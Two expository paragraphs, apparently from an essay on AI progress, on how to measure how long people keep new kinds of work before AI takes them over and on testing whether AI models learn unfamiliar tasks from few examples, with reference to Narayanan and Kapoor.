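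Any comparison of how long people keep new kinds of work before AI takes them over has to use tasks of the same age. If an employer averages only the tasks that AI has already taken over, recent ones will always seem short-lived, because a task that began three months ago can have lasted three months at most. Anthropic could probably make this comparison, since it already uses internal documents to rate how much of its research AI does, but its published index measures only AI's share of current work.

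A break from trend in AI research would be more likely to cause one in the economy if AI could learn new tasks from little data. A reader of Asterisk asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they considered it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Evaluators could test this by recording how many examples each new model needs to reach the same reliability in an unfamiliar field. If the number fell from 10,000 to 10 within two years, AI that had automated its own research might need far less of the slow real-world feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to limit progress. But a model may need few examples because its developer has already trained it on similar work, so evaluators would also have to inspect its training data.
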